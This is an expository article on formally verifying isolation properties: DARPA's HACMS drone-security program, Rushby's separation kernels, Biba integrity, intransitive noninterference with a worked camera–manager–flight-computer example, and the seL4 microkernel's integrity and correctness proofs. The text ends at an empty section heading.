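# Isolation, Integrity and Noninterference as Specifications: HACMS, seL4 and the Question of Harm

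## What HACMS set out to prove, and where specifications come from

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) was a research program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that ran from August 2012 to spring 2017. It aimed to produce software for drones, helicopters and ground vehicles that a remote attacker could not take over. The researchers used formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software conforms to a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Some HACMS specifications concerned flying, such as the zone an aircraft may not leave. Many others described only how the parts of a computer system may affect one another, and an engineer could have reused them almost unchanged in a pacemaker.

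### Why DARPA wanted proofs

A modern car contains between about 30 and 100 small computers, which run the brakes, the throttle, the door locks and in some models the steering. *The HACMS program* (2017), by the program's three managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, describes attacks on such cars shortly before HACMS began. In 2010 Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that a car's internal networks are all connected, so anyone who plugs a device into the diagnostic port under the steering wheel can replace the software on every computer in the car. A year later they did it without touching the car. They got in through a virus on a repair shop's diagnostic computer, a flaw in the hands-free Bluetooth interface, the car's built-in cell phone link (which took 128 calls on average), and a song on a CD that played normally on a PC but ran the attackers' code on the car's CD player. Also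 in 2011, Jerome Radcliffe wirelessly made his own insulin pump deliver wrong doses.

The usual defences of desktop computing suited such machines badly. In DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), a briefing for would-be contractors, Kathleen Fisher, then the program's manager, pointed out that anti-virus scanners look for known flaws and miss new ones, and that a third of vulnerabilities were in security software itself. A patch for a vehicle may also have to go through lengthy approval, or force a recall. Until then, makers of control systems had mostly relied on keeping them off networks. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report on the program's aircraft work, attributes the problem partly to manufacturers later adding network connections to devices designed on the assumption that failures would be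 random and independent, which an adversary's attacks are not.

### Vehicles, attackers and the first assessment

DARPA divided the program into three 18-month phases. At the end of each, the researchers handed working vehicles to a Red Team of professional penetration testers, who checked whether the vehicles still did their job and how hard they were to break into. Draper Laboratory led the Red Team, the security company Assured Information Security made most of the break-in attempts, and Oxford University contributed verification tools.

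The vehicles came in pairs, one open for every researcher on the program to study and change, and one proprietary or otherwise restricted, accessible only to people with ties to the organisation behind it. Researchers developed their tools on the open vehicle, and the restricted vehicle's own engineers then applied them. The air pair was a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Seffers and Ackerman's *Software Increases Unmanned Craft Survivability* describes the original ground pair as the LandShark, an open-source robot for border patrol and mine clearing, and an American-built car. By the end of the program, a ground team was working on an Army research robot and a self-driving heavy transport truck, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group responsible for the program's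 operating systems.

The threat model set out what an attacker was assumed to know and be able to do. Attackers had complete knowledge of the vehicle, including its architecture, its design history and all its source code, so security could not depend on keeping secret how the software worked. But they had no physical access to the vehicle, and the program assumed that the hardware was correct. Fisher and colleagues defend the restriction to remote attacks on the grounds that one person can attack many vehicles at once by radio, whereas a comparable physical attack needs far more resources. Early on, the program also excluded many aspects of communications security.

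The Red Team first attacked the vehicles as they stood. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the team's final report, found "substantial vulnerabilities" in every platform. The testers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the aircraft themselves. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues' *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (2018) reports that they broke into the helicopter in less than an hour, through configuration and memory faults in third-party components. With that access they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues' *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). DARPA's later case study, *HACMS*, says that Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune to such attacks.

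Fisher and colleagues give the Red Team six weeks, while Fisher told Seffers and Ackerman at the time that it had spent one month on each vehicle, which she did not consider much. On either figure, the aircraft started with weak security. It is less clear that the makers had done their work badly by their own standards, because neither had built its aircraft to meet the requirement used in the first assessment. Boeing had designed the helicopter for safety rather than security, and Fisher and colleagues think the quadcopter's manufacturer probably cared more about ensuring that somebody could always take control of it than about keeping the wrong person out.

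### What a proof is relative to

HACMS was meant to supply the missing requirement and then prove that the software met it. DARPA set the bar at "high assurance", by which it meant software that is functionally correct and also satisfies the appropriate safety and security properties. Fisher's 2012 briefing contains the form of theorem that the agency had in mind. Paraphrased, it runs:

> If the hardware satisfies description H, and the surroundings satisfy description E, then the program implements functional specification F, obeys the safety and security policies P, and stays within the resource limits R.

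People have to write all five of these, and the theorem is only as good as what they write. If H or E is false, the proof is still valid but doesn't protect the vehicle. If P omits a requirement that matters, the software can satisfy P and still violate that requirement.

This happened with CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy proved correct, meaning that the machine instructions it produces behave as the source code prescribes. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs that his group had found by testing C compilers with random programs, some of them in CompCert. According to Fisher and colleagues, CompCert's bugs were in the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time, and in the model of the hardware, which the proof took as given. Regehr's group found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, where the other compilers all had them.

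The proof of CompCert is machine-checked, as were the most important proofs in HACMS. An ordinary mathematical proof has to persuade expert readers, whereas a machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step against the rules of logic. People then mostly need to judge the statement of the theorem, including its assumptions, because a proof assistant cannot check whether a specification captures what its writers wanted.

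HACMS also depended on a verified kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It runs with full privileges over the hardware and controls which program gets which memory and when each program may run, so a flaw in it exposes everything that runs on top. A microkernel contains only the code that needs those privileges, while device drivers, file systems and the like run outside it as ordinary programs. HACMS used a microkernel called seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of C code and was small enough for its developers to have proved it correct before the program started. An engineer can configure seL4 to divide a computer into partitions, which the kernel keeps apart from one another. On the HACMS aircraft, the camera software ended up in its own partition.

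### Who writes the specification

In HACMS, the source of a specification depended on what was being proved. Draper's verification group took its specifications from government requirements, coding standards and conversations with the software's developers. Some were standard properties with fixed definitions, such as freedom from deadlock (the system never reaches a state from which it cannot move). Others applied to only one program, such as the specification for a small demonstration program that two lights should blink on and off forever.

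Longer specifications tend to be harder to get right. A compiler's correctness can be specified in one sentence, because the source program already states what the output should do. Fisher and colleagues note that there is no concise way to specify a microkernel's correctness, and they suspect this is one reason seL4 took so much more effort to verify than CompCert.

The Air Team, led by Rockwell Collins, had no source program on which to base the aircraft's specification, so it had to start from decisions about who may do what. Cofer and colleagues set out two. First, an authorised user may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, since it would be wrong to limit in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone. The security requirements therefore cover whether a command is genuine and well-formed, not whether it is wise. Second, nobody can keep an attacker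 off the radio spectrum, so the team could not promise that a genuine command would always arrive. It could require the aircraft to reject unauthorised commands and to behave in a set way when the link failed.

The team then worked top-down, turning known attacks from a public catalogue and generic principles such as user identification and secure communication into statements about the aircraft, for example that it executes only well-formed commands from the ground station. It also worked bottom-up, setting out to eliminate common programming weaknesses whatever the software was for.

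Such choices can be wrong even when the proofs are correct. In its last assessment, the Red Team found that testers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its braking was poorly modeled.

### General properties and application requirements

The two directions correspond to two kinds of specification. A general property, also called "domain-independent" in the literature, can be stated without reference to what the system is for. Memory safety is the standard example: a program accesses only memory allocated to it, and only while that memory remains allocated. "The camera software cannot write to the flight software's memory" is also a general property, even though it names two particular programs, because replacing the names with A and B would remove nothing a proof needs. The kernel needs a record of which memory belongs to which program, but no information about cameras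 or altitude.

An application requirement, such as "the aircraft stays inside this zone," refers to the system's task or its surroundings. Someone has to define the zone precisely for each new mission, and to enforce it the software needs an estimate of the aircraft's position and a model of how fast it can turn or stop.

Some of the program's requirements are partly general and partly specific to the aircraft. "Only authenticated commands reach the motors" is general in what it excludes, but someone who knows the aircraft has to define a well-formed command. Even the sentence about the camera required a decision of this kind. A and B could be any pair of programs, so an engineer had to decide that the camera should not be able to alter the flight software but the ground-station link should be able to influence it in some way.

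General properties are attractive largely because they save verification effort. Fisher and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever verify all software to full functional correctness, and advised concentrating on parts that many systems can share, such as kernels and compilers. One proof about a kernel then applies to a quadcopter, a helicopter and a truck. According to Klein and colleagues, the method works only for systems whose architecture alone, meaning the division into parts and the connections between them, is enough to enforce the property the designers want.

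DARPA wanted more than that from the start. The 2012 briefing counts an attack as successful if it injects arbitrary code, forces sensors to deliver false values, or prevents users from achieving their mission. Stating the last condition requires knowing what the mission is, while the first can be stated without knowing anything about the vehicle.

The same divide appears when the software in the partition is an AI system and the worry is harm, meaning that a person is made worse off than they would otherwise have been. Isolation is a general property which guarantees that partitions can neither alter nor read one another's data except through channels the designers allowed. One view is that isolation limits what an AI system can do to people, because the system can reach them only through those channels, however badly it behaves inside its partition. The other view is that isolation does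 not address harm, because the channels exist so that the system can act on the world, and a harmful act through one of them violates no proven property.

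## Integrity and noninterference defined, with a worked example

Whether isolation bears on harm depends partly on what a proof of isolation guarantees. Computer scientists defined these guarantees between the 1970s and the early 1990s, mostly for military computers shared by people with different security clearances. seL4's developers later proved that their kernel satisfies a version of the most refined definition, intransitive noninterference.

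### One machine that behaves like several

The secure kernels that military researchers designed in the 1970s typically enforced a system-wide rule that information may move from a lower classification to a higher one but never down. Real systems needed exceptions. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) gives the example of a print spooler, the program that queues users' documents for a shared printer. The spooler has to run at the highest classification to read everybody's documents, but the rule then forbids it to delete a less classified document after printing it, because less cleared users can see the deletion. Designers therefore made the spooler a "trusted process", with permission to break the rule. Security now depended on the spooler as well as the kernel, and nobody had a precise account of what to prove about the two together.

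Rushby thought it was a mistake to make the kernel enforce a system-wide security policy. He suggested imagining each component in its own box, connected to the others only by wires. His main example is a device that encrypts messages on their way from a computer to a network. A "red" component receives the readable messages, an encryption unit scrambles them, and a "black" component sends them out. Message headers have to bypass the encryption unit because the network must be able to read the addresses. A small program called a censor checks that the traffic on this bypass looks like headers. The red software is too large to verify, but with separate boxes, only the censor and the encryption unit have to work correctly. Red and black have to communicate, so security depends on which channels connect them.

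Separate boxes are expensive, so Rushby proposed a "separation kernel" that recreates them on a single processor. If no component can distinguish the shared processor from a private one with wires attached, then a system that was secure with separate boxes remains secure. The kernel needs no information about classifications, encryption or printers. An early separation kernel ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment and took up about 5,000 words of memory. It did no scheduling, so each program ran until it gave up the processor. A program could therefore starve the others, which Rushby classed as a reliability problem, not a security problem.

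He gave six conditions for proving that such a kernel isolates its partitions, which he called "regimes". The two most important apply when the kernel executes an operation for one regime, red. Red's part of the machine must change exactly as red's own private machine would have changed, and the part belonging to another regime, black, must not change at all. The other four cover input and output devices and the choice of the next instruction.

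These conditions establish complete isolation, with no channels, but the encryption device needs some. Rushby's solution was to "cut the wires". If red and black communicate through a shared memory location X, he replaces it in the proof with two unconnected locations, X1 for the writer and X2 for the reader. If the partitions are then completely isolated, X must have been the only channel. Eleven years later, in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) reported that this argument was subtly flawed, although the method for proving complete isolation had survived with minor corrections. A definition that covered permitted channels directly would make cutting the wires unnecessary.

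### Integrity as the dual of confidentiality

The rule about classifications protects secrets. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba asked what rule would protect data from corruption. His example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs read it, so it can't be very secret. But military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so very few programs should be able to change it. No single secrecy level lets many programs read the database while letting only a few change it.

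Biba's answer was to give every program and every piece of data a second label, an integrity level. The best-known of his policies, strict integrity, turns the secrecy rules upside down:

| | A program may read data if | A program may write data if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality | the data's secrecy level is at or below its own | the data's secrecy level is at or above its own |
| Integrity | the data's integrity level is at or above its own | the data's integrity level is at or below its own |

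The limit on writing blocks direct sabotage, where an untrusted program overwrites important data. The limit on reading blocks indirect sabotage, where a trusted program uses bad data or a malicious subroutine and does the damage itself. Biba compares the first to attacking someone with a knife and the second to poisoning their food.

The limit on reading is a practical problem because important programs often need data from less important ones. Biba also considered a "low-water mark" policy, under which a program may read anything but drops to the integrity level of the worst data it has read. He found its behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program could lose write access to files it needed and would have to restart to regain it. Later work on kernels, including seL4's, mostly uses "integrity" for the limit on writing alone, meaning that a partition cannot change data it has no permission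 to change.

Biba explicitly limited what integrity guarantees. A person of integrity keeps to a code, which may or may not be a good one. Similarly, a program has integrity if outsiders cannot make it depart from the behaviour its creators intended. Whoever initially checked the program is responsible for judging whether that behaviour is right. Biba's policies also did not cover flaws inside the program, which he left to program verification.

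### Noninterference: delete the actions and compare

Rules about reading and writing are only as good as the meanings of "read" and "write". Rushby points out that someone could swap the two meanings in the classic secrecy model, satisfy every axiom, and still have a system in which secrets flow downwards. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, avoided the problem by defining security through effects. Under their definition, which they called noninterference, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can see.

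In the formal model, the computer is a machine that is always in some state. Partitions perform actions on it, such as reading a register or making a system call. Each action moves the machine to a new state and returns an output to the partition that performed it. A flow policy lists which partitions may affect which others. The notation u → v means that partition u may affect partition v, and u ↛ v means that it may not. Every partition may affect itself.

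In the notation of Rushby's 1992 paper, a machine is secure for a flow policy if

> output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

for every sequence of actions α and every action a. The symbols mean the following:

- s₀ is the state in which the machine starts.
- α is a sequence of actions, which any of the partitions may have performed in any order.
- run(s₀, α) is the state that the machine reaches from s₀ after all the actions in α.
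- a is one further action, and output(s, a) is what the machine returns for it in state s.
- dom(a) is the partition that performs a. It is the observer. ("Dom" stands for "domain", the usual word in this literature for a partition.)
- purge(α, v) is what remains of α after deleting every action by a partition u with u ↛ v.

The left side is what the observer receives after everything that happened. The right side is what it would have received if the partitions that may not affect it had done nothing. If the two are always equal, the observer cannot learn anything about those partitions by performing action a, not even whether they were active.

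The definition covers only what the model counts as an output. If the outputs leave out how long an operation takes, for example, one partition can signal to another by slowing that operation, and the equation will still hold. Goguen and Meseguer noted that users may get information in other ways outside the system, which they did not try to describe. They also set aside user authentication, faults, and the secrets that someone can infer by combining information they are allowed to have.

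### When data has to pass through a filter

Rushby's encryption device, in which red must not affect black directly, does not fit this definition. Under the policy red ↛ black, the purge deletes all of red's actions, and black must receive the same outputs without them. The device cannot satisfy this, because red is the source of every message black sends. The policy red → black is too weak, since it permits red to send black anything.

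The trouble arises in every policy where A may affect B and B may affect C, but A may not affect C. Rushby could find only one sensible reading of such a policy under the simple definition. B must consist of two halves isolated from each other, one receiving from A and the other sending to C, so nothing from A reaches C. He also proved that policies without this pattern, called transitive policies, are exactly those that classification levels can express. Filters, censors and declassification (the deliberate release of secret data) all need intransitive policies.

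Goguen and Meseguer at first believed that their definition could handle such cases, but they recognised the error in a second paper. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory repair, in the mid-1980s. The repair is to delete fewer actions, keeping an action by A if B acted afterwards, since B may have passed something on to C, and deleting it otherwise.

Rushby's version does this with two functions. The first, sources(α, v), collects the partitions that could have influenced v during α, either directly or through a chain of others. It works backwards from the end of the sequence. Writing a·α for the action a followed by the sequence α:

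> sources(empty sequence, v) = {v}
>
> sources(a·α, v) = sources(α, v) ∪ {dom(a)}, if dom(a) → w for some w in sources(α, v)
>
> sources(a·α, v) = sources(α, v), otherwise

The second function, ipurge (for "intransitive purge"), keeps an action only if its partition is among the sources at that point:

> ipurge(a·α, v) = a·ipurge(α, v), if dom(a) is in sources(a·α, v)
>
> ipurge(a·α, v) = ipurge(α, v), otherwise

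The definition of security is the same equation as before with ipurge in place of purge. For transitive policies the two functions delete the same actions, so the new definition includes the old one as a special case.

### A camera, a manager and a flight computer

An example aircraft has three partitions: a camera C, a mission manager M and a flight computer F. The camera may affect the manager (C → M) and the manager may affect the flight computer (M → F), but the camera may not affect the flight computer directly (C ↛ F). The camera acts (c1), then the manager (m1), then the camera again (c2), and finally the flight computer acts (f1) and reads the output.

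To find what F may depend on, start at the end and work backwards:

| Action | Partitions that can reach F from here on | Intransitive purge | Simple purge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f1 | F | keep | keep |
| c2 | F | delete | delete |
| m1 | F, M | keep | keep |
| c1 | F, M, C | keep | delete |

At c2, the only partition on the list is F, and the camera may not affect F, so c2 is removed. Then m1 adds M to the list. At c1, the camera has a permitted route to F through M, so c1 stays. The intransitive purge leaves c1, m1, f1, while the simple purge leaves only m1, f1.

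Two memory registers, x and y, which both start at 0, show the difference. The camera writes to x, the manager copies x into y, and the flight computer reads y. Let c1 set x to 1 and c2 set it to 2. In the full sequence, m1 copies the 1 into y before c2 overwrites x, so f1 returns 1. With c2 deleted, f1 still returns 1, so this sequence passes the intransitive test. With c1 deleted as well, m1 copies a 0 and f1 returns 0. The system is therefore insecure under the simple definition, even though it works as its designers wanted.

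Now suppose an engineer mistakenly makes f1 read x instead of y. The full sequence returns 2 because the camera last wrote 2. The intransitive purge removes that write, and the shortened sequence returns 1. The outputs differ, so the definition correctly identifies a direct channel from the camera to the flight computer.

The manager, M, in this example copies whatever the camera writes without checking it. The system is still secure under the intransitive definition, because the flow policy only requires the camera's data to go through M. What M does with the data is a separate problem, as Rushby remarks about the encryption device. If M is there to reject malformed data, it is a trusted component, and somebody has to write a specification for it and prove that M meets it.

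### From all runs to single steps

The equation covers every possible sequence of actions, and there are infinitely many, so nobody can check them one at a time. In a later paper, Goguen and Meseguer therefore introduced what they called an unwinding theorem, which replaces the claim about sequences with conditions on individual actions.

The method starts by deciding, for each partition u, which parts of the machine's state u can observe. Write s ~u t if the states s and t look the same to u. In the camera example, F observes y and M observes x, so two states that differ only in x look the same to F and different to M. Rushby's conditions for the simple definition are:

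- **Output consistency.** If s and t look the same to the partition performing a, then a returns the same output in both: output(s, a) = output(t, a).
- **Step consistency.** If s ~u t, then after any action a the two resulting states still look the same to u: step(s, a) ~u step(t, a).
- **Local respect.** If dom(a) ↛ u, then a changes nothing that u can observe: s ~u step(s, a).

Here step(s, a) is the state that follows s when a partition performs a. The conditions suffice because, if the full and purged sequences run side by side from the same starting state, the two runs continue to look the same to u. When an action is allowed to affect u, both runs perform it, and step consistency keeps them looking the same to u. When an action is not allowed to affect u, only the full run performs it, and local respect keeps u's view of that run unchanged. The final states therefore look the same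 to u, and by output consistency u receives the same output from both. An induction on the length of the sequence makes this rigorous. Rushby also proved a converse, that for any machine secure under the simple definition, some choice of views satisfies all three conditions.

The camera example is insecure under the simple definition, so it should fail the unwinding conditions, and it does. Two states with the same y but different values of x look the same to F. After m1 copies x into y, they look different, which violates step consistency. Letting F observe x as well would restore step consistency but violate local respect, because the camera's writes would then change F's view.

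For intransitive policies, Rushby weakened step consistency and left the other two conditions alone. The states s and t now have to look the same both to u and to the partition performing the action:

> if s ~u t and s ~dom(a) t, then step(s, a) ~u step(t, a)

When M acts, what F observes afterwards may depend only on what F or M could observe before. The camera example satisfies this. The version in which F reads x fails because output consistency requires x to be in F's view, so the camera's writes violate local respect.

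Rushby disagreed with Haigh and Young here. They had kept step consistency unchanged and altered local respect, without formally defining the change. He used a small system of registers, much like the one above, to argue that no reading of their condition was satisfactory. He also argued that their theorem was probably either false or of little use. He had a proof assistant check his own theorem, which was a sensible precaution given the history of failed attempts.

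A second theorem lets an engineer check security using a table that lists which memory locations each partition may read and write. If the machine enforces the table, and the flow policy contains u → v whenever partition u may write a location that partition v may read, then the machine is secure for that policy, even if the policy is intransitive. The harder part is enforcing the table. A partition's outputs must depend only on locations it may read, it may change only locations it may write, and any new value it writes may depend only on what it may read.

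*Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, adjusts the earlier definitions to fit a real kernel. Those definitions assume that each action belongs to a fixed partition, but a kernel that receives a system call has to look up which program is running, so the partition depends on the state. A scheduler can also leak information, for instance if it decides whether to run one partition by checking whether another has work to do. The paper therefore treats the scheduler as a partition that may affect all the others but that no other partition may affect. The proof then has to show that the choice of the next partition doesn't depend on what the partitions do. Noninterference covers both halves of isolation, since the paper classes one of its two unwinding conditions, a form of weakened step consistency, as confidentiality and the other, a form of local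 respect, as integrity.

### Why a single run cannot refute it

Many specifications, such as "the aircraft stays inside this zone", describe what must or must never happen in each run of a system. A single flight test that records the aircraft outside the zone proves that the system violates this specification.

Noninterference differs in that a single run cannot show a violation. Suppose a tester runs the faulty camera system once and F receives the output 2. In another system F might always receive a 2, whatever the camera did, and that system would be secure. The fault appears only when the tester compares this run with a second one, without c2, in which F receives a 1. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the word *hyperproperty* for specifications of this sort. An ordinary property of runs is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set.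 A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its runs is one of them.

Testing is still useful if the tester compares runs. A pair of runs with different outputs refutes noninterference, but pairs with equal outputs show only that those pairs are fine. To be sure, the tester would have to try every sequence of actions. A single run can reveal an integrity violation, such as the camera changing a register it has no permission to change, because the tester can compare the register before and after. Showing that someone can learn a secret takes two runs in which the secret differs.

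Noninterference compares runs from the same initial state with some actions deleted, so it gives little assurance about secrets that were in memory from the beginning. Von Oheimb, in *Information Flow Control Revisited*, added a complementary property called nonleakage. In the form that Murray and colleagues use, two runs perform the same actions from starting states that may differ only in data with no permitted route to the observer, and the observer must not be able to tell the runs apart. Von Oheimb called the combination of the two properties noninfluence.

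Verifiers prefer to reason about a short abstract description of a system and then show that the code refines it, meaning that everything the code can do is something the description allows. This is enough for an ordinary property of runs, since the code has no runs that the description lacks, but it may not be enough for a hyperproperty such as noninterference. For example, a description might allow a system call to return either 0 or 1. An implementation that always returns one bit of another partition's password refines this description, but it leaks that bit. Murray and colleagues rule out any choice in the description whose result a partition could observe, so their version of noninterference carries over from the description to the code.

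### Memory safety

Like kernels, memory safety keeps parts of a program's state apart, but it does so within ordinary software. It is the rule that a program touches only memory it currently holds. A program breaks this rule if, for example, it writes past the end of an array or uses a pointer to memory it has already released. C permits both mistakes. Languages such as Java prevent them by checking array bounds as the program runs and by reclaiming memory only when nothing in the program can reach it.

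This definition is a list of forbidden events, so a single run in which one of them occurs shows that a program violates it. *The Meaning of Memory Safety* (Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce, 2018) asks what a programmer gains when none of these events can occur. It studies a small language in which a program can get a pointer only by allocating memory or by finding the pointer in memory it can already reach, never by guessing a number. The paper proves that a program in this language can neither affect nor be affected by memory it cannot reach. Adding any amount of unreachable memory does not change what the program does, apart from the identities of newly allocated blocks, and the program leaves the added memory unchanged.

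That is a noninterference result in which the unreachable memory acts as a partition that may neither affect the program nor be affected by it. It holds even if the program is full of bugs or its author is malicious. This allows local reasoning, in that a programmer can hand a library some of the program's data and be certain, without reading the library's code, that the rest will be intact afterwards.

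The paper's idealized language has unlimited memory, and a program cannot turn a pointer into a number and inspect it. Real languages relax these conditions, and each relaxation weakens the guarantee. If memory can run out, a program may learn something about the rest of the system from a failed allocation. If memory is not cleared before reuse, a program may find another's old data in it. These weaknesses affect secrecy more than integrity, since neither lets a program change memory it cannot reach.

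### The only input is the flow policy

In the equation for noninterference, the states, actions and outputs describe the machine, and only the arrows depend on what people want from the system. The equation doesn't refer to the system's task, so noninterference is a general property. Memory safety doesn't even need the arrows, because the program's own pointers determine what it can reach.

Somebody who knows the application still has to choose the arrows. Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages of work: finding out what security a community needs, expressing those needs formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They consider only the last stage purely mathematical. They thought that most work on computer security had ignored the social setting in which people use the systems, and that the same system might need different policies in different organisations.

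The definitions also apply so widely because they cover "every sequence of actions α". In the machine model, a program running in a partition is a way of choosing the next action. If the equation holds for all sequences, it holds for whatever sequence a program produces, even if the program has not been written yet or is an attacker's replacement for the original. A kernel proof can therefore assume that the software above the kernel is malicious. The threat model in Murray, Matichuk and colleagues' *seL4* treats all software outside the kernel this way once the system has started, and assumes that the programs cooperate to break the flow policy.

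The equation also holds for any command the manager sends the flight computer over a permitted channel, whether to climb or to dive into a crowd.

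## What was proved about seL4, and under what assumptions

seL4's developers proved in three stages that the kernel keeps partitions apart. In 2009 they finished a proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification prescribes. In 2011 they proved that the specification enforces integrity, and in 2013 that it also enforces confidentiality. Both security results carry over to the code, because the code can do only what the specification allows, although confidentiality needed extra work before this argument held.

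### Capabilities

Programs on seL4 get all their access to the rest of the machine through capabilities. A capability is a token that refers to one object and lists what its holder may do with it. The object might be a page of memory, a thread (one running sequence of instructions) or an endpoint, through which threads send each other messages. To have the kernel act on an object, a program must name a capability for it, and the kernel rejects the request unless that capability carries the necessary right. The kernel keeps capabilities in its own memory and programs refer to them by address, so, as Murray and colleagues point out, a program cannot forge a capability even though it can make up an address.

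Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, contrasts this with Linux in *The seL4 Microkernel* (2025). On Linux, a program's access depends on who is running it, so an untrusted program that a user downloads to process one file can normally open all of that user's other files. On seL4, the user can give the program capabilities to that file and an output file, and the program can't reach anything else.

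A program also needs a capability to unused memory to create a new thread or page, and the kernel converts that memory into the new object. One program therefore cannot use up memory that belongs to another. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, call this arrangement essential to the security proofs because it assigns each part of the kernel's own working memory to a particular program.

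When the machine starts, an initial thread holds all the authority in the system. It creates the partitions, distributes capabilities among them and then destroys itself. In the example of the camera C, the manager M and the flight computer F, the registers x and y would be pages of memory on seL4. The initial thread would give C a capability to write to x, M capabilities to read x and to write to y, and F a capability to read y.

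### From specification to C code

The top layer of the 2009 proof is an abstract specification, which describes what each system call does, how programs encode its arguments, and what happens when an interrupt arrives, but not how the kernel does these things. The version in the 2013 proof is 4,970 lines long and written in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. An executable specification below it adds the data structures and algorithms. The developers generated this layer automatically from a prototype in Haskell, a high-level programming language, and then wrote the C code by hand so that the kernel would run fast. The proof does not depend on the prototype.

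Refinement connects the layers. A lower layer C refines a higher layer A if

> results(C, s, α) ⊆ results(A, s, α)

for every starting state s and every sequence of events α, where results(C, s, α) is the set of observable states that C can reach from s by α. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so a property that holds in every run of the abstract specification also holds in every run of the code.

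Functional correctness excludes buffer overflows in the kernel. An overflow, a write past the end of an array, may let an attacker take control. The abstract specification describes everything that each system call changes, and no call in it overwrites neighbouring memory. Code with an overflow would behave in a way the specification does not allow, so the refinement proof would fail. The developers also had to prove that every system call finishes and that the code never performs an operation whose effect is undefined, such as using a null pointer.

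Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every system call. One of the most important is that every reference the kernel might use points to an existing object of the expected type. This is hard to maintain because programs can delete objects and reuse the memory. Searching the whole system for leftover references before each deletion would be slow, so the kernel checks only whether one capability has any descendants, which are capabilities derived from it. The developers used a chain of invariants to prove that this check is enough.

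These guarantees cover only the kernel. The camera software can still overflow its own buffers, and an attacker who exploits this can take over the camera's partition. Refinement also does not show that the specification is good. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their result shows only that the code has no more bugs than the specification. They responded by proving further properties of the specification, starting with integrity.

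### From C code to machine code

The developers turned the C code into machine code with GCC, a large compiler with bugs. A compiler could also be malicious and insert a back door into every kernel it builds. Proving GCC correct was not practical, so they checked only its output for seL4.

An automatic tool translates the C code and the machine code into a common, simple notation that mainly records the order of operations. It then splits both versions into small pieces and uses solvers, programs that decide logical questions automatically, to check whether corresponding pieces always behave alike. If they all do, the machine code refines the C code, regardless of how the compiler works or whether anyone tampered with it.

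By 2014 this check succeeded with moderate GCC optimisation for every function in the original proof, except the machine-interface functions, whose correctness that proof had assumed. With GCC's usual, stronger optimisation, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. Moderate optimisation typically made system calls 15–25% slower, which Klein and colleagues thought acceptable where security matters most. The solvers work outside Isabelle/HOL, so the user has to trust the checking tool, but that is much less to trust than a whole compiler.

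### Authority confinement and integrity

A running system can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, too many for anyone to read through to decide whether the camera can reach the flight software. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, therefore uses an access-control policy that summarises them. An engineer labels every thread, page and other object, usually with one label per partition, and draws a graph of the rights each label has over the others, such as Read, Write or Send. On the example aircraft, x could carry the camera's label and y the manager's. The graph would then give M the right to read C's data and F the right to read M's.

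The policy is an upper limit on authority. A kernel state conforms to it if the graph includes all the authority held in that state, so the graph may also include authority that no component holds. Here it would let M read everything with the camera's label, although M's only capability is to x.

By the authority confinement theorem, if a policy meets certain conditions and the kernel's state conforms to it, then the state after any call the running thread can make to the kernel also conforms to it. A program therefore cannot acquire more authority than the policy allows, whatever sequence of calls it tries.

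The integrity theorem covers the same policies, states and calls. It proves that a call changes the state only in ways the policy permits the caller to change it. If the policy gives C no authority over M, then no call by the camera changes y. microkerneldude's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021), a post on Heiser's blog, points out that the kernel also will not write to forbidden memory on a program's behalf.

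Each theorem covers a single call. The state after the call still conforms to the policy, so both theorems apply to every call in a run of any length. As with noninterference, the limits hold whatever program makes the calls, even a complete copy of Linux controlled by an attacker.

The conditions on the policy mostly keep labels meaningful. The running thread's label must have every right over itself and must not have complete control of another label. If one label can send capabilities to another, the two must be treated as one label. A shortcut for calling a service in another partition gave the caller so much power that engineers could use it only between programs with the same label.

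Sewell and colleagues required these conditions only of whichever program is running, because some systems need a component with more power. Their example is a device that lets one terminal switch between two networks of different classification without letting information pass between them. A large, untrusted copy of Linux does the routing and can reach only one network at a time. To switch, a small manager program deletes the router, starts a fresh one and connects it to the other network. The manager needs access to both networks, so the kernel cannot stop it from joining them. The theorems limit the router whenever it runs, but someone has to prove separately that the manager behaves correctly.

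The integrity proof required no changes to the kernel. The developers had already removed a few violations that an earlier proof exposed. These involved rights that made little sense, such as a read-only capability to a thread.

### Deriving the flow policy

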